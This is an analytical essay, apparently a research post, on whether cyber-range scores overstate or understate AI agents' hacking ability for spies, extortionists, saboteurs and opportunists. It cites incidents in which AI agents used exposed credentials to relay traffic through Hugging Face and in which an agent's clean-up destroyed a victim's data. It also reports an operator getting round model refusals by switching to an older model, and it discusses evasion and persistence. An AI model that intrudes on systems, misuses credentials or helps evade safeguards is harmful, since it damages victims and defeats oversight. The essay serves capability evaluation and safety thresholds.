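Known intrusions are a biased sample, because people learn about an intrusion only when somebody detects it or chooses to disclose it. Suppose agents carry out 20 noisy intrusions and 80 quiet ones, and defenders discover 80% of the noisy ones and 5% of the quiet ones. The public record would then contain 16 noisy intrusions and 4 quiet ones. A reader would conclude that agents are usually noisy, although most of the intrusions were quiet. The reader might also conclude that defenders always catch agents eventually, because every intrusion in the record was discovered.

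Less conspicuous cases can easily escape attention. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small program there that relayed their internet traffic. OpenAI describes this in its report on the July attack, but has no evidence that the two were connected and doesn't say whether Hugging Face noticed at the time. Without the much more conspicuous intrusion in July, there might have been no investigation thorough enough to uncover the May activity.

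Identifying an attacker as an AI agent is also difficult. Hugging Face could tell from its logs that it was facing an automated system, but did not know which model was behind the attack. The connection to OpenAI became clear on 20 July, when the two companies compared their findings and found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. A victim with fewer logs, facing a single agent instead of hundreds, might record the intrusion as the work of a person.

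Laboratories' accidents are probably overrepresented for the same reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI hold their agents' transcripts and can reconstruct events that no victim noticed, whereas criminals don't publish theirs. This makes documented criminal campaigns especially valuable, such as the one against nine Mexican government bodies that the company Gambit Security described. The attackers in these campaigns also know that the network is real and that they can be caught. But a human attacker may step in when the AI gets stuck or becomes too noisy. To compare such a campaign with an autonomous run in a range, an evaluator would need to know whether the human or the AI made each mistake, and which of them recovered from it.

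## Judging whether a range score is too high or too low for a given attacker

The agent that succeeds on one try in five at each of ten stages scores 100% in a range where failures have no consequences. On a network where one failure in 20 ends the operation, the retry formula gives it a score of 16%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on who is using the agent and against whom. A crashed server can ruin an intelligence operation but may be only a minor annoyance to a criminal with 300 other companies to target.

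The table gives a rough judgement for four kinds of attacker. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Attacker | Usually fatal | Hardly matters | Score from a static range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy | An alert that somebody investigates; a crash on the device that provides the access | Delays and lost routes | Too high |
| Extortionist | Containment before the theft or encryption | Discovery afterwards; short lockouts | Too high if a SOC works at night, otherwise perhaps about right |
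| Saboteur | An early shutdown of the plant | Office mistakes that nobody connects with the plant | Too high, unless the range includes the plant's reactions |
| Opportunist | Losing something that every attack depends on | Almost anything that happens at one victim | Often too low for the whole campaign |

### A spy who has to stay for months

A spy who reaches the goal still has to keep the access. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's cases went undiscovered for 122 days. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would cover about half a percent of that time.

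To have an even chance of going undiscovered for 122 days, a spy must keep the daily risk of discovery to about 0.6%. An evaluator could not measure a risk that small with a dozen runs of a day or less.

Time also changes which mistakes matter. BRICKSTORM intrusions last more than a year on average, but Mandiant notes that organisations typically keep logs for only 90 days. If nobody investigates an early mistake in that time, the evidence disappears, though a new mistake on day 200 can still end the operation. Kutscher adds that BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups, so this kind of spy may keep its foothold after a restart that would remove a careless agent's.

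Evaluators have little information for correcting a spy's range score. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) found that tests of AI hacking often overlook evasion and persistence (keeping access over time). The paper's own test used a model that is now very old, but Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra, which did far better at network attack than at evasion, suggest that this omission still matters.

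### An extortionist who needs a few hours

Ransomware groups work much faster. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a security company's analysis of 661 intrusions, found that the median intrusion went undiscovered for three days. Attackers first tried to reach the victim's Active Directory servers after a median of 3.4 hours. They deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours.

Where attackers stole data, defenders typically noticed the attack less than two hours after the theft. An alert stops an extortionist only if somebody acts on it before the theft or encryption. After that, the attacker often contacts the victim anyway. A ten-minute lockout delays an attacker only briefly, but one that lasts until an administrator arrives in the morning could take up the whole night.

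Sophos also saw groups that failed to encrypt anything but stole data they could sell or use for extortion. A range that scores only the final goal would record these attacks as failures and understate what the attacker gained.

The victim matters as much as the attacker when judging a range score. Among customers that Sophos already monitored, the median time to discovery was two days, compared with five for those that called in its incident responders. Monitoring probably explains some of the difference, though the two groups may differ in other ways. About 84% of the cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Many of these presumably have nobody watching alerts overnight, so a static range may be a fair model of them.

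### A saboteur with one plant in mind

The evidence on sabotage is thin, and much of it comes from the Triton attack. There, the intruders' mistakes in the office network apparently did them little harm, but faulty malware on the safety controllers ended the operation.

An evaluator has to define the saboteur's goal before scoring anything. An early shutdown is a fatal failure if the goal is to damage equipment at a chosen moment, but if the goal is only to stop production, it is a success, at least until the plant restarts.

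Zero Energy has no industrial equipment, so its results apply only to the office part of such an attack. A range with a simulated plant is more useful, but its score will still be too high if a wrong command can't stop the plant and bring engineers to inspect the controllers. A saboteur who wants one particular plant also can't switch to another target after failing.

### An opportunist with a long list

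AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker with limited skills who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker guessed weak passwords on login pages exposed to the internet. Inside the victims' networks, most attempts at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks failed because the services were patched or the flaw did not affect the version in use, and the attacker moved on to easier targets. The same attacker would have scored close to zero in a range with one hardened network.

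A more automated campaign began in July 2026. Sela (2026) reconstructed it from the operator's server in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*. Between 10 and 15 September the operator launched 105 attack projects, and the agents compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. In one case an agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data, which was irreversible for the victim but did not stop the campaign.

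Dividing 27 by 105 gives 26%, but this is only a rough success rate because records of 57 projects were missing and "compromised" covers anything from partial access to stolen credit cards. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes a campaign against more than 1,200 sites, which suggests a rate of around 8%, and neither campaign needed a high success rate.

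Suppose an attacker has a 16% chance of succeeding against each of 20 companies, and the attacks are independent. The chance that all 20 attacks fail is 0.84 to the power 20, or about 3%. The attacker therefore has a 97% chance of at least one success, and the average number of victims is 3.2.

When failure had consequences, this agent's chance against a single company fell from 100% to 16%, but the campaign's chance of finding a victim fell by only three percentage points. The effect on cost was larger. A completed scan in Sela's campaign cost about $25 on average, according to the operator's own records, so each victim would cost about $156 at a 16% success rate. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker with 300 targets would have a 95% chance of at least one victim, though each victim would cost about $2,500 on average. For an opportunist, cost per victim is a more useful measure than the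 success rate.

### When one failure affects every target

The attacks in a campaign are not independent, because they use the same servers, exploits and AI models. Suppose the attacker works through the 20 companies one at a time, and each failed attack has some chance of ending the campaign, perhaps because the victim shares the address of the attacker's server with everyone else.

| Chance that a failed attack ends the campaign | Chance of at least one victim | Average number of victims |
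|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 78% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 49% | 0.9 |

These figures would be too low for an attacker who hits all 20 companies in one night, before any warning can spread. Sela's operator attacked up to tens of companies a day, and the agents' successful intrusions usually took less than a day.

In practice, warnings seem to spread slowly. AWS gave its partners the addresses of two servers used in the firewall campaign. It believes this made the attacker less effective, but gives no figures. AWS first saw both servers on 11 January and last saw them on 18 February, so the attacker apparently kept the same infrastructure for 38 days. AWS also warns that recognising the attacker's tools is of limited help because legitimate testers use them too.

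Patches can take even longer to have an effect. In the 52 cases where Sophos could identify the flaw, attackers exploited it a median of 322 days after the vendor published a warning or patch. More than two-thirds of those cases involved the same flaw in SonicWall's products, so the median is weak evidence about other software. The data also exclude companies that installed the patch and escaped attack. No patch would have stopped the firewall campaign, which relied on weak passwords.

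AI companies can also interrupt a campaign against all its targets at once by blocking an account or training their models to refuse. According to Sela, newer Anthropic models refused the operator's requests, so the operator used the older Claude Opus 4.6. The refusals kept the operator from using better models but did not end the campaign.

Targets can also be so similar that an exploit works at all of them or at none. If such an exploit has a 16% chance of working against 20 companies, the chance of at least one victim is also 16%. The average number of victims is still 3.2, so the average alone can't distinguish this campaign from one with independent targets.

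### Reasons for error in both directions

Some of the reasons a score may be wrong have measurements behind them, and others are still only arguments.

| Reason | Effect on the score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token and time budgets | Too low | Measured: Mythos Preview was still progressing on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens |
| Weak software around the model | Too low | Measured, with one run each: GPT-5 did far better in ARTEMIS than in CyAgent |
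| No human operator to step in | Too low | Seen in live attacks, but the size of the effect is unknown |
| Fewer routes than a large, untidy network | Too low | Argued |
| No defenders | Too high | Measured in a few runs, with results that depended heavily on the network |
| Free retries | Too high | Calculated from assumed values of h |
| Crashes and lockouts that wear off | Too high | Argued |
| Safeguards switched off | Too high for public models | Refusals seen in live attacks, but the size of the effect is unknown |

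The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports two of the reasons a range score may be too low. It notes that outsiders have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests found, by building better software around them. It also notes that an AI system may fail in a test at something a human could easily handle.

Some criminals correct their AI agents during an intrusion. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports what Sophos learned about the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware. The group's agents mapped networks, collected passwords and moved between machines, while people broke in and deployed the ransomware. One operator told an agent to stop guessing passwords for domain administrators and try "less noisy" methods. An unsupervised agent in a range might have kept guessing until its budget ran out.

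A ransomware attack on British schools may have involved a similar division of labour. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu examined nine retries. In each, the next command came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten everything, while moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu thinks this looks like a person choosing each task and a model handling the retries, but the investigators had no access to the attacker's machine.

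An attack agent can still fail when humans help it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the Aurora group used an agent against ten victims in April and May 2026, and it did not always achieve its objectives.

An evaluator could measure how much occasional human help raises the score by letting a person give one short hint whenever an agent gets stuck. Suppose an agent finishes 30% of its runs and gets stuck in the rest. If hints let it finish half of the stuck runs, its success rate would rise to 65%. Publishing both rates would cover an agent working unattended and one with an occasional supervisor.

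Attackers can also practise. Sophos is highly confident that the Aur0ra group used AI to test its tools against EDR products before its associates used similar technology in attacks. Failures in the group's own lab had no consequences, so an evaluator who penalises every failed attempt would give too low a score to an attacker who rehearses.

Untidy networks may be easier to attack than a carefully built range, but the effect is hard to quantify. Sophos found unprotected machines in 29% of its cases and missing multi-factor authentication (a second login step) in 59%. A range builder who sets up every machine correctly removes these openings. But Sophos sees only organisations that needed help, and a large network also has more dead ends on which an agent can waste its budget. A fair test would run the same agent on a tidy and an untidy copy of one network.

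### A form for reporting results

No single percentage fits all four attackers. The form below is filled in for an invented agent and ten-stage office network. For simplicity, every successful run has the same number of failures.

| Entry | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Attacker the number is meant for | An extortionist with a foothold and one night to work |
| Defender | Endpoint software that can block programs; no SOC; no memory between runs |
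| Budget | 10 hours, 50 million tokens, about $200 a run |
| Success when failure is free | 30 of 40 runs, or 75% (95% interval: 60% to 86%) |
| Success if 1%, 5% or 20% of failures are fatal | 66%, 41% or 5% |
| Share of fatal failures that halves the score | 5.6% |
| Tries per success | 22, of which 12 failed |
| Failures by severity, per successful run | 9 delays, 2 lost routes, 1 lost foothold |
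| Unsuccessful runs | 6 ran out of time, 4 lost the operation |

With the severity counts, a reader can use a separate h for each level of severity instead of a single h for all failures. If a delay has a 1% chance of being fatal, a lost route 5% and a lost foothold 20%, the success rate is about 49%. A reader who knows that the SOC ignores lockouts but investigates every crash can choose different values.

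Even the harshest figure, a 5% chance of success per company, is not very reassuring for an opportunist, because 20 independent attacks would give about a 65% chance of at least one victim. The form is not much help in judging a spy, because each run ended after ten hours at most. A saboteur should be marked "not applicable", because the invented range has no industrial equipment.

### Using the score in a threshold decision

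AI companies set thresholds for hacking ability at which they require stronger safeguards, and the wording of a threshold determines which figure on the form is relevant. One of Meta's thresholds, as listed by the Frontier Model Forum, is the automated compromise of a corporate network that follows best practice. A hardened static range provides some evidence about this threshold, but the Forum notes that companies have not agreed on what best practice means. Best practice could reasonably include a SOC. Anthropic's wording in the same list includes "hard-to-detect" intrusions, and an evaluator can't judge whether an intrusion is hard to detect without a defender or at least a detection system.

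The Forum also leaves open whether a threshold should count the combined effect of many novice attackers or only the help a model gives one attacker planning a large attack. A company worried about novices should look at the chance of success across many targets and the cost per victim. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it lowers the cost of stages that used to require time, labour or expert knowledge. By that argument, the company should compare the cost per victim with what the same attacker would pay without the model.

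A score that is too low can falsely reassure a company about a dangerous model, and one that is too high can raise a false alarm about a useful one. If a false reassurance would do R units of harm and a false alarm A units, restricting the model is the better choice when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds A / (A + R). This threshold is 50% if both errors are equally harmful, and 10% if a false reassurance is nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

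*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that capability measures do not estimate how likely real incidents are, which also depends on who gets access and whom they attack. The 75% in the invented result therefore does not mean that the agent would compromise three out of four companies, and reading it that way would invite false alarm. But citing the 5% figure as proof of safety would require good evidence that, at typical victims, one in five failed actions leads to eviction. The upper limit for the Hugging Face intrusion was about 0.03% per failed action, which suggests that the rate at some victims is far lower than one in five.

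When false reassurance would do more harm than a false alarm, a company should base its decision on the lower plausible values of h until it has tested the model against defenders. It can lift a restriction later if those tests go well. If it hosts the model, it can also tighten access after a mistake, but that won't help companies that attackers have already broken into. It can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it should interpret the score most cautiously when considering an open release.
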